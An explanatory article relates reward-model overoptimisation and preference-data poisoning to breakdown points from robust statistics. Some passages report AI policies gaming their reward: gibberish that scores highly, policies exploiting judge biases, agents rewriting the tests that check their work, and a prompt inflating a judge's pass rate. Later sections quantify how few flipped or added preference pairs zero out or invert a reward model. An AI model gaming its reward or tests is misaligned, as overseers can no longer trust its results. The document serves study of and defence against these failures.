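# Breakdown Points for Reward Models under Adversarial Optimisation

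## Reward models and what it means to optimise against them

A reward model is a program that scores text for how much people would like it. It is usually a large language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Developers fit it to human judgements of which of two answers is better, then use its scores to train another language model to give answers people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions in the right format, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Most of the difficulty in optimising against a reward model arises because the reward signal is, in Lambert's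 words, "at best a proxy objective".

Even when a reward model ranks ordinary answers well, strong enough selection on its score finds bad answers that score highly. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2, a public accuracy benchmark, scored optimised gibberish above answers written by GPT-5. Random text scored low, so it took a search to find gibberish that scored well. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) had already obtained high scores from three other leading reward models for poor answers, including some with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle.

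In statistics, the breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted observations that can make an estimate worthless. It is much less clear whether a similar number can express how much selection is safe.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer, but nobody recorded by how much.

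To get from such choices to a score, the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If r were a weighted sum of fixed features, this would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. In practice, developers adjust the whole language model by gradient descent. The data determine only differences in score, because adding five to every score changes no probability. The zero point is therefore a convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*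 (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets it at the average score of the human-written summaries in its dataset.

People disagree about which answer is better, which limits how well any score can predict a single choice. In the summarisation work, hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which fitted a reward function to people's comparisons of short video clips, also allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters err at some constant rate, however far apart the two clips are. The Bradley-Terry formula alone has no minimum error rate, so it implies that raters comparing two answers ten points apart should choose wrongly only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

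On ordinary answers, a reward model's scores can match human preferences very well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared score differences with people's actual choices, and the two matched closely for a model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. That check covers only the range of scores they tested. To test higher scores, they split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model gave lower scores. Bai and colleagues did not regard this as conclusive, since the two models may share errors, in which case the real gap would be larger than the measured one.

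The *proxy reward* is the score that someone optimises, and the *gold reward* is the score that stands for what people really want. The gold reward can't be measured directly, so experiments need a substitute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a larger reward model in place of humans. This makes measurement easy, but it leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

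### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and the KL budget

The two usual ways to optimise against a reward model are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n draws n outputs from the language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The language model before optimisation is called the *base policy*.

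Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw during its own training. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, defined as

KL(new policy, base policy) = average of log(p_new(y) / p_base(y)), over outputs y drawn from the new policy.

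The distance is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose a high-scoring trick appears in one of every hundred outputs from the base policy. A policy that uses the trick every time, but keeps the base policy's relative probabilities among outputs that contain it, is log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base policy. If the trick appears in one of every million outputs, the distance is 13.8 nats.

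For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of the base policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1). The log-ratio in the definition is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u under that density is −1/n.

| n | KL (nats) | Chance that the chosen output is in the top 1% by proxy reward |
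|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when every output is so unlikely that the n draws almost never contain a duplicate, which is roughly true of long answers, but it is a poor estimate for short ones. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

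The last column of the table matters as much as the KL. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64 about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores, while benchmarks average a reward model's accuracy over all scores. A defect confined to the top 1% would barely change a benchmark result but could still determine what users see. When n is well below 100, however, the top 1% has little effect on the average outcome, no matter how bad it is.

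KL divergence works fairly well as a measure of optimisation pressure, the strength with which selection or training favours proxy reward, within a single method. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the outputs, and also to make them worse. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which adds KL without changing the proxy or the true reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, concludes more generally that distance alone cannot rank methods by their exposure to reward-model error, because that exposure depends on where the errors lie relative to the outputs a method can reach. Any safe KL limit, in nats, therefore has to be stated for a particular optimiser.

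### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

The general worry is older than language models. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart's original remark concerned monetary policy, and held that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody leans on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

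- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes into a region where the relationship that once linked proxy and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** proxy and goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy does not move the goal, as when longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run long.
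- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the choice of proxy.

These variants differ in how much harm they can do. In the regressional case, if gold reward and noise are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. Gold reward did fall in their experiments, so something else had to be at work, and they mainly suspected the extremal variant. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the same account in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They say strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where surface features such as length or tone dominate the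 score.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues set the adversarial variant aside because they judged models at the time too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That reason no longer holds, since the survey by Wang and colleagues covers policies that exploit the biases of the judge scoring them and agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

*Overoptimisation* is the regime in which gold reward falls as proxy reward rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Only the strong form is overoptimisation. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at finding defects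 stayed the same. Measured by precision, this is an example of the weak form, because the system got neither better nor worse.

Optimising against an imperfect proxy need not lower the gold reward. If the proxy is the gold reward plus a constant, its scores are wrong but it still ranks answers correctly, so best-of-n does no damage at any n. Real reward models seem to lie between this harmless case and proxies that do cause a fall. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of tasks and learned reward models and found that downturns were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is reassuring about moderate selection, but each prompt had only 32 answers, so the result does not cover n = 1,000.

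Where gold reward rises and then falls, the practical problem is to stop in time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "hacking threshold" as the n at which gold reward under best-of-n stops rising. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n with a well-tuned n is statistically and computationally optimal when the aim is to win comparisons. Without that tuning, best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking, the broader term for gaining proxy reward without doing the task.

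### Corrupting the data and searching the outputs

Here, an adversary is whatever produces the worst case. It may be a malicious person, or a training algorithm that keeps whatever scores well without identifying the reward model's weaknesses.

Such an adversary can corrupt the training labels by flipping some preferences or adding false pairs before the reward model is fitted. It can also supply dishonest votes to a preference aggregator (a rule that combines many votes, rankings or scores into one). Or it can leave the data alone and search for outputs that a finished reward model scores wrongly.

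Classical robust statistics covers corrupted labels and corrupted votes. In both cases, corrupting some of the data moves an estimate, and the breakdown point is a fraction of the data. Searching for outputs that a finished reward model scores highly is different, because the scoring function is fixed and no data changes, so there is no corrupted fraction to measure. The reward model can still fail even if all its training labels were honest. The amount of search increases instead, measured in draws, nats or training steps.

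Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when it produces two answers that the proxy reward ranks one way and the gold reward the other. Any reward model with less than perfect accuracy has such pairs. In their synthetic tests, similar answers sometimes met this criterion by chance, so they also required the attacking answer to have an above-average proxy reward and a gold reward about two standard deviations below average. Even with this stricter criterion, a reward model's robustness depends on how hard such answers are to find, not just on whether they exist. As of 2025, they knew of only one reliable way to measure that difficulty, which was to run RLHF and see how long reward hacking took to set in. This gives a tolerance in units of optimisation, but it is specific to the optimiser, the prompts and the stand-in for human judgement. It is an open question whether a reward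 model has a tolerance independent of these, as an estimator has a breakdown point.

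## The breakdown point in robust statistics

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate, such as averaging a list of scores. Suppose five people score an answer 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The mean is 5.4 and the median, the middle score, is 5. If someone enters the 7 as 700, the mean rises to 144 but the median stays at 5. A larger error would raise the mean further, without limit. Two bad scores can move the median, but only within the range of the original scores. For example, replacing the 4 and one of the 5s with huge numbers raises the median to 7, the furthest any two replacements can move it. An adversary who controls three of the five scores can make the median as large as they like, because if all three are huge, the middle score is one of them.

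If "worthless" means wrong without limit, the breakdown point in this example is 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median.

### Huber, Hampel and the finite-sample version

The standard model of bad data comes from Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992). Most observations follow the distribution F that the statistician has in mind, and a fraction ε follow some other distribution H, about which the statistician knows nothing:

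observed distribution = (1 − ε)F + εH

Huber assumed that F is normal and looked for the estimator of its centre that does best in the worst case. He found a family of estimators that lie between the mean and the median.

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalled that the thesis had worked out how estimates respond to tiny amounts of contamination, which raised the question of how far from the model those results could be trusted. The simplest guide was the distance to the nearest "pole", the nearest distribution at which the estimate becomes infinite. Some recent work, such as *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*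 (2026), credits a 1967 paper by J. L. Hodges with the finite-sample definition. Hampel acknowledged the inspiration but pointed out that Hodges's "tolerance of extreme values" was a narrower idea and that the term "breakdown point" does not appear in that paper.

Hampel's definition applies to infinitely large samples. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber popularised a simpler one for a sample of n observations, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write essentially as follows:

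breakdown point of T at x = (1/n) · min{ k : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞ }

Here T is the estimator, x is the clean sample, and the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over every sample y that differs from x in at most k observations. The version for Huber's contamination model replaces the count k with the fraction ε:

ε*(T, F) = inf{ ε : sup over H of |T((1 − ε)F + εH) − T(F)| = ∞ }

A third version lets the adversary remove chosen data as well as add some. It measures contamination by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines breakdown points for both additive and total variation contamination, and the two can differ for some estimators.

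Some authors report the largest fraction of corrupted observations an estimator can tolerate, rather than the smallest fraction that breaks it. By that convention, the MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) give the mean a breakdown point of 0 rather than 1/n, and the median of five scores 2/5 rather than 3/5. The two conventions differ by one observation, which hardly matters in a large sample.

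Replacing one observation x₁ with y moves the mean of n observations by (y − x₁)/n. This shift can be made arbitrarily large, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. If fewer than half the observations are bad, the median stays between the smallest and largest original observations, because more than half are still genuine. For odd n, it takes (n + 1)/2 bad observations to break the median, so its breakdown point tends to 1/2.

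The trimmed mean discards the k lowest and k highest observations and averages the rest. If k observations are bad, the remaining values still lie within the original range, but if k + 1 are enormous, one of them survives the trimming and enters the average. The breakdown point is therefore (k + 1)/n, or about 10% for a large sample with 10% cut from each end. With the five scores and k = 1, the trimmed mean stays at 5.33 when the 7 becomes 700, but rises to about 237 when the 6 is also entered as 700.

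### Tiny, moderate and fatal contamination

A breakdown point does not measure the damage done by smaller amounts of contamination. In the example, a single bad score can move the median from 5 to 6. Loh (2023), in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" because it ignores the distribution of the data.

For tiny amounts, statisticians use the influence function, the rate at which an estimate changes when an infinitesimal share of the data moves to one value x:

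IF(x) = limit as ε → 0 of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

where δₓ is the distribution that always gives x. For the mean, the contaminated estimate is (1 − ε)μ + εx, where μ is the clean mean, so the influence is x − μ. It grows without limit as x moves away. For the median m, a point above m shifts the estimate to the place m′ where (1 − ε)F(m′) = 1/2. For small ε this means F(m′) is about 1/2 + ε/2. Since F rises near the median at a rate equal to the density f(m), the influence is 1/(2f(m)), however far away x lies. For a standard normal distribution, that is 1.25.

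An estimator has *bounded influence* when its influence function has an upper limit, as the median's does. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) uses the usual name for such estimators, B-robust, and explains that they are appealing because a small amount of contamination causes only a limited bias, approximately. The approximation is local and can be badly wrong at larger fractions of contamination.

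For a given fraction ε, the relevant quantity is the maximum bias:

b(ε) = sup over H of |T((1 − ε)F + εH) − T(F)|

Plotted against ε, this is the maximum-bias curve. The largest absolute value of the influence function normally gives its slope at zero, and the breakdown point is the ε at which it becomes infinite. For the median, the worst contamination lies entirely on one side, so the equation above holds exactly and b(ε) is the distance from m to the point where F equals 1/(2(1 − ε)). For standard normal data this gives:

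| Contamination ε | Shift of the median predicted from its influence function | Maximum bias of the median | Maximum bias of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.07 | infinite |
| 12.5% | 0.16 | 0.18 | infinite |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.43 | infinite |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.97 | infinite |
| 49% | 0.61 | 2.06 | infinite |
| 50% | 0.63 | infinite | infinite |

Hampel's rule of thumb is that the prediction from the influence function is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable somewhat beyond half of it. The prediction is a little less accurate for the median, where it is 13% too low at a quarter of the breakdown point and 27% too low at half. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) notes that the full curve can be calculated only for some estimators and some distributions.

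Two estimators with the same breakdown point can react very differently to the same errors. Many robust estimators choose the value t that solves

ψ(x₁ − t) + ψ(x₂ − t) + … + ψ(xₙ − t) = 0

where the function ψ sets how hard an observation pulls at a given distance. With ψ(r) = r this gives the mean, and with ψ(r) equal to the sign of r it gives the median. If ψ is symmetric in the two directions, never decreases and has a ceiling, the breakdown point is 1/2, as Huber (1984) showed in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*. A *redescending* ψ instead falls back towards zero at large distances, so the estimator all but ignores remote observations. With ψ(r) = r·exp(−r²/2), an observation one unit away pulls hardest and one five units away hardly pulls at all.

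Redescending estimators ignore observations beyond a distance set by a tuning constant. Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, notes that as this constant grows, the estimate comes to resemble the ordinary mean, yet the breakdown point rises towards 1/2. An error that goes to infinity eventually passes any fixed distance and stops affecting the estimate, whereas a moderate error can still do about as much harm as it would to the mean. Regression shows a similar pattern. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* reports a simulation in which a cluster of outliers moved around the regression line, using estimators that all have a breakdown point of 50% in large samples. The bias was appreciable only when the cluster was at an intermediate distance. An adversary facing such an estimator should therefore choose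 moderate errors over extreme ones.

Whether an estimator breaks also depends on how the bad data is arranged. A redescending estimator breaks only if the bad observations form a fairly tight cluster. Tyler notes that even a majority of bad data does not break it if the bad observations are more scattered than the good ones. The common reading of the breakdown point as the share of bad data an estimator can tolerate is therefore true only for the worst arrangement.

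Robust estimators usually give up some precision on clean data in exchange for this protection.

### When the output has limits

In all these definitions, "arbitrarily bad" means infinitely far from the clean estimate. An estimator whose output is confined to a fixed range therefore never breaks down by these definitions, however much of the data is contaminated. Under the MIT notes' convention, any such estimator has a breakdown point of 1, even if one bad observation can move its output from one end of the range to the other.

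Correlation is the textbook case. It always lies between −1 and 1, so its bias can never exceed 2, and someone has to choose what counts as breakdown. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) calls this "not as clear-cut" as for an average. It adopts a sensible definition from 1997, under which a correlation estimate breaks down when contamination gives perfectly correlated variables a negative correlation.

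Limits on the scale can also change which estimator looks safer. Suppose the five scores must lie between 0 and 10, so that nobody can enter 700. The largest shifts an adversary can cause are then:

| Scores replaced, out of five | Largest shift of the mean | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5 |

The median is better while the genuine scores are a majority. With three or four bad scores it is worse, because it jumps to the end of the scale while the mean moves there gradually. If a shift of 1.2 would be a disaster, the median is safer, because it takes two bad scores to move it that far and only one to move the mean. If only a shift of 4 would be a disaster, the mean is safer, because it takes four bad scores to shift it that much, compared with three for the median.

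The *breakdown function* records this dependence by giving the contamination needed for every size of shift. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, define it, for an estimator T and a clean distribution p, as

ε*(δ) = inf{ ε > 0 : sup over q with TV(p, q) ≤ ε of d(T(p), T(q)) ≥ δ }

TV is total variation distance and d is any distance between outputs. The function gives the smallest contamination with which an adversary can move the output by at least δ. Setting δ to infinity gives the ordinary breakdown point. Goibert and colleagues needed the whole function because they study rankings, and the distance between two rankings has a maximum. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) likewise replaces infinity with a chosen threshold and recovers Donoho and Huber's definition as a special case.

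Another option is to keep defining breakdown as an infinite distance but change how distance is measured. An estimate of spread, such as a standard deviation, can fail by growing without limit or by collapsing to zero. If the distance between two spreads is the absolute logarithm of their ratio, zero is infinitely far from every positive value, and the usual definition covers both failures. Davies and Gather's *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups"* (2005) shows that this method works for any set of values chosen as failures, but the method can't be used to judge whether that choice was sensible.

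### Why one half is the ceiling

The 50% ceiling on how much bad data an estimator can tolerate depends on a symmetry called *equivariance*, which means that when the data change in a certain way, the estimate must change correspondingly. For an average, adding c to every observation must add c to the estimate. Textbooks often explain the ceiling by saying that beyond 50% nobody can tell the good data from the bad, but Davies and Gather argued that this explanation is incomplete.

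To prove this, suppose that replacing half of an even number of observations can never move the estimate by more than some distance M. Now add a number c to half the observations. The new sample differs from the original in half its observations, so its estimate lies within M of the original estimate. The new sample also differs in half its observations from one in which *every* observation has moved by c. By equivariance, the estimate for that fully shifted sample is the original estimate plus c. The new estimate must therefore lie within M of two values that are c apart, which is impossible once c exceeds 2M.

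Davies and Gather illustrate this with the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ. As λ grows, every estimator with this symmetry must break down. Their general theorem gives an upper bound of (1 − Δ)/2 on the breakdown point, where Δ is the largest share of the data that a suitable transformation leaves unchanged. A shift changes every observation, so for averages Δ is zero and the upper bound is 1/2.

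The ceiling on the breakdown point does not hold without equivariance. An estimator that always returns zero never breaks down, but it is useless. A more practical example is the least-squares slope of a regression line, clipped to lie between −n and n, where n is the sample size. The estimate is bounded for any given n, so its breakdown point is 1, and because the limits widen as the sample grows, it still converges to the true slope. Equivariance rules out clipping, because a clipped estimate stops changing with the data once it reaches a limit. Davies and Gather did not know of anyone who had proved a ceiling below 1 for reasonable estimators without relying on equivariance.

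They also found the connection fragile. If the fourth number in the sample above is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the two halves are no longer exact copies, and one can construct an equivariant estimator that does not break down there. The median still breaks down, so some further property of the median must be responsible. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, did not see this as a problem, because breakdown is a worst-case idea and one bad sample is enough to prove the bound. The median's behaviour at the altered sample follows from the fact that raising observations never lowers the median.

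### The dispute over a broken estimate

Other replies questioned whether an estimate has to go to infinity to be broken. Genton and Lucas (2005), in their *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups"*, consider a series in which each value depends partly on the one before. A single enormous outlier drives the least-squares estimate of that dependence to zero, an ordinary value in the middle of the allowed range. They would call an estimator broken when its result no longer carries information about the clean data. By this definition, one extreme outlier breaks the clipped slope, because it pins the estimate at n or −n whatever the other data are.

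Davies and Gather make two objections to this in their rejoinder. First, adding a tiny data-dependent term to the clipped estimate makes it vary again, which restores its breakdown point to 1 without making it any more useful. Second, an estimate that carries no information can still be harmless. If the law forced German insurers to assume a male life expectancy of 75 whatever their records showed, they would notice the effect but survive. An assumed 65 would ruin them, because it is much further from how long people actually live. On this view, the harm depends on the distance from the right answer, which is a good argument against counting every constant estimate as broken. It is less convincing as a defence of requiring an infinite error for breakdown, since the error that would ruin the insurers is finite.

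The sharpest disagreement was about correlation. Hampel pointed out that the original definition did not involve equivariance and that correlation had been one of its intended uses. He cited an unpublished 1978 thesis by Yves-Laurent Grize, which gave breakdown points of 0.29, 0.25 and 0.21 for three rank correlations in one case. For other distributions, two of the three reached 1. Hampel said he was disappointed at first that the results were so untidy, but he thought the thesis valuable.

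Davies and Gather replied with a small experiment. They took 20 points with a rank correlation of −0.33 and moved points one at a time into a rising pattern. The correlation was 0.28 after three moves, 0.88 after nine and 1 after fourteen. By one of Grize's definitions this counts towards breakdown, yet each value described the points fairly at that stage. They then took 20 numbers near zero and moved numbers one at a time about 200 units to the right. The median was still around zero after nine moves and jumped to about 100 on the tenth. In their view, only the median broke down. The experiment is good evidence that a breakdown point is most informative when an estimator fails abruptly. If the estimator degrades gradually, the threshold is a matter of choice, and it is more useful to plot the estimate against the number of points moved than to report a single threshold.

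Davies and Gather concluded that in every case they knew without a rich symmetry, either a breakdown point of 1 was attainable, or "breakdown" was the wrong word, or the definition was inadequate. They did not claim to have proved that breakdown is meaningless without such a symmetry. Where no acceptable definition exists, they suggested comparing how far contamination moves different estimators, which does not require any estimate to grow without bound.

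### Preference data have a smaller symmetry

A reward model with fixed features and Bradley-Terry preferences is a logistic regression, which Davies and Gather treat as a case where their theorem gives no upper bound on the breakdown point. They construct an estimator that penalises large predictions and show that, with k features and n observations in no special alignment, its breakdown point is 1 − k/n. With ten features and 1,000 comparisons, the breakdown point is 99%.

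Such a model's weights stay finite even when 99% of its labels are bad, but its preferences can still be wrong. If an adversary reverses every label, the same estimator returns the original weights with their signs reversed, so the model gives higher scores to the answers people disliked.

Reversing all the labels is a symmetry, though a small one, because doing it twice restores the original data. It still yields a different kind of ceiling. Suppose an adversary reverses a random half of the labels in a very large dataset. The dataset then looks the same if all its labels are reversed, so an estimator that respects the symmetry must return weights equal to their own negatives. Those weights must be zero, so the model gives every answer the same score. Davies and Gather (2006), in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, use small symmetries in a similar way. They count an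 estimate of a direction as broken when contamination leaves it undefined, and they obtain a ceiling of 1/2 for directions from a symmetry with two elements.

Half the labels is only an upper limit here, and an adversary who chooses which ones to reverse may need far fewer. The argument also works only if giving everything the same score counts as failure, although zero is a valid value for a regression weight. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) proposes essentially this standard for classifiers, under which they break down when they do no better than a random guess.

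## How much corrupted training data a reward model tolerates

Besides flipping labels and adding false pairs, an adversary can rewrite the answers in existing pairs. The usual model for flipped labels is Huber's mixture, in which flipped pairs make up a share ε of the data. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, use this model with ε below one half. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead let the adversary inspect the whole dataset and then change both labels and answers in up to a fraction ε of the pairs.

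Labels also contain errors when there is no adversary, and these errors are seldom spread evenly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) simulates raters who err most often on close comparisons, and short-sighted raters who judge a robot's movement mainly by how it ends. Asking raters to explain their choices may not catch the errors. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared chatbot answers and justified each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they missed 91% of these swaps.

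### Tolerance depends on what the adversary may change

The simplest case to analyse is a linear reward model, which developers can fit by logistic regression on feature differences. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, build one by removing a language model's last layer, which leaves a list of features φ for each answer, and scoring the answer by a weighted sum w·φ. For a pair with feature difference x = φ(A) − φ(B), the model gives a preference for A the probability σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If y is 1 when the rater preferred A and 0 otherwise, the fitted weights satisfy

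sum over all pairs of (y − σ(w·x))·x = 0

Flipping one label moves this sum by exactly x, up or down, whatever the weights are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases its theory of label flipping on this kind of fixed shift. An adversary who can only flip labels is limited to the feature differences already in the data, while one who writes new answers can choose larger differences.

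Suppose there is one feature, every pair differs by one unit of it, and raters prefer the answer with more of it 80% of the time. The fitted weight is log 4, or 1.39. The adversary wants to bring it down to zero:

| Corruption | Share of the final dataset needed |
|---|---|
| Random flips | 50% |
| Chosen flips | 30% |
| Added pairs, differing by one unit | 37.5% |
| Added pairs, differing by ten units | 5.7% |
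| Rewritten pairs, differing by ten units | 5.5% |

Random flips are inefficient because some of them correct raters' mistakes. With any other method, corrupting more than the share in the table makes the weight negative, so the model starts to score the answers people disliked above the ones they preferred.

With several features, an adversary may be able to produce the same reward model by flipping fewer labels. The labels affect the fitted weights only through the sum of y·x, which has one component per feature. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips give the same model, and the adversary can use the smallest. Kusaka and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the size of the smallest set. In their experiments, they reduced the number of flips in existing attacks most when there were few features relative to the amount of data.

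### Weights that shrink to zero

In the table, a larger feature difference lets the adversary succeed with fewer added pairs. If the difference has no limit, a handful is enough. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved this for logistic regression in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, showing that two added outliers per slope are enough to shrink every slope to zero. If the clean data have a finite estimate, added outliers can never send it to infinity, whereas a single one can do so in linear regression.

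The proof compares the fitted weights with weights of zero. Zero weights give every label a probability of 50%, so the loss (negative log-likelihood) is log 2, or about 0.69, per pair. Weights that rank a pair the wrong way by z points have a loss of at least z on that pair. Suppose there are ten features and 1,000 honest pairs, and for each feature the adversary adds two pairs with the same enormous difference in that feature and opposite labels. Zero weights have a total loss of 707 on the 1,020 pairs, so any weights that get a single added pair wrong by more than 707 points fit worse. Any appreciable weight on a feature gets one of its two added pairs wrong by more than that, so the fitted weights must be close to zero. The 20 added pairs are 2% of the data, and the share needed tends to zero as the honest dataset grows.

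Croux and colleagues wrote about models with a constant term, but their argument also works without one. The same argument shows that adding two pairs is enough to erase one chosen weight, while the others adjust.

Replacing honest observations can instead make the estimate infinite. This happens when some set of weights ranks every recorded pair correctly, because the likelihood then keeps improving as those weights grow. Croux and colleagues cite Andreas Christmann's 1994 result that the number of replacements needed to reach this state depends only on the sample, so it is the same for every sensible estimator. They therefore thought replacement a poor way to compare estimators here, and defined breakdown by added points that send the slopes either to infinity or to zero. Slopes shrinking to zero are harder to notice because their standard errors need not explode, as they do when the slopes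 go to infinity.

For a reward model, the two failures have quite different consequences. Kusaka and colleagues give the standard formula for the policy that maximises reward minus τ times the KL divergence:

new policy(y) ∝ base policy(y) × exp(r(y)/τ)

If every score is the same, KL-penalised reinforcement learning returns the base policy, and best-of-n picks at random. The preference training is wasted, but the policy learns nothing bad from it. If every score halves, best-of-n makes the same choices as before, and reinforcement learning behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled. Exploding scores are more dangerous because they make the penalty negligible.

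The small numbers in the theorem depend on unlimited feature differences, which may not be possible with text. Yang and colleagues assume feature vectors of length at most 1, so no difference exceeds 2, and the adversary must then corrupt a fixed share of the data. Another defence is to ignore observations with extreme features. Croux and colleagues tested this on samples of 100 observations with 11 badly placed outliers added. The outliers badly biased the ordinary estimate but left the weighted one almost unbiased. This filter can't catch a flipped label on a pair with ordinary features.

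### Random flips in trained networks

Random flips shrink scores more gently. If raters prefer A with probability p, then after a share ε of flips the recorded probability is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

If each preference label has less than a 50% chance of being flipped, the majority preference for each pair survives. At a 20% chance, a true lead of three points looks like 1.2 points, and no lead can look larger than log 4, or 1.39 points.

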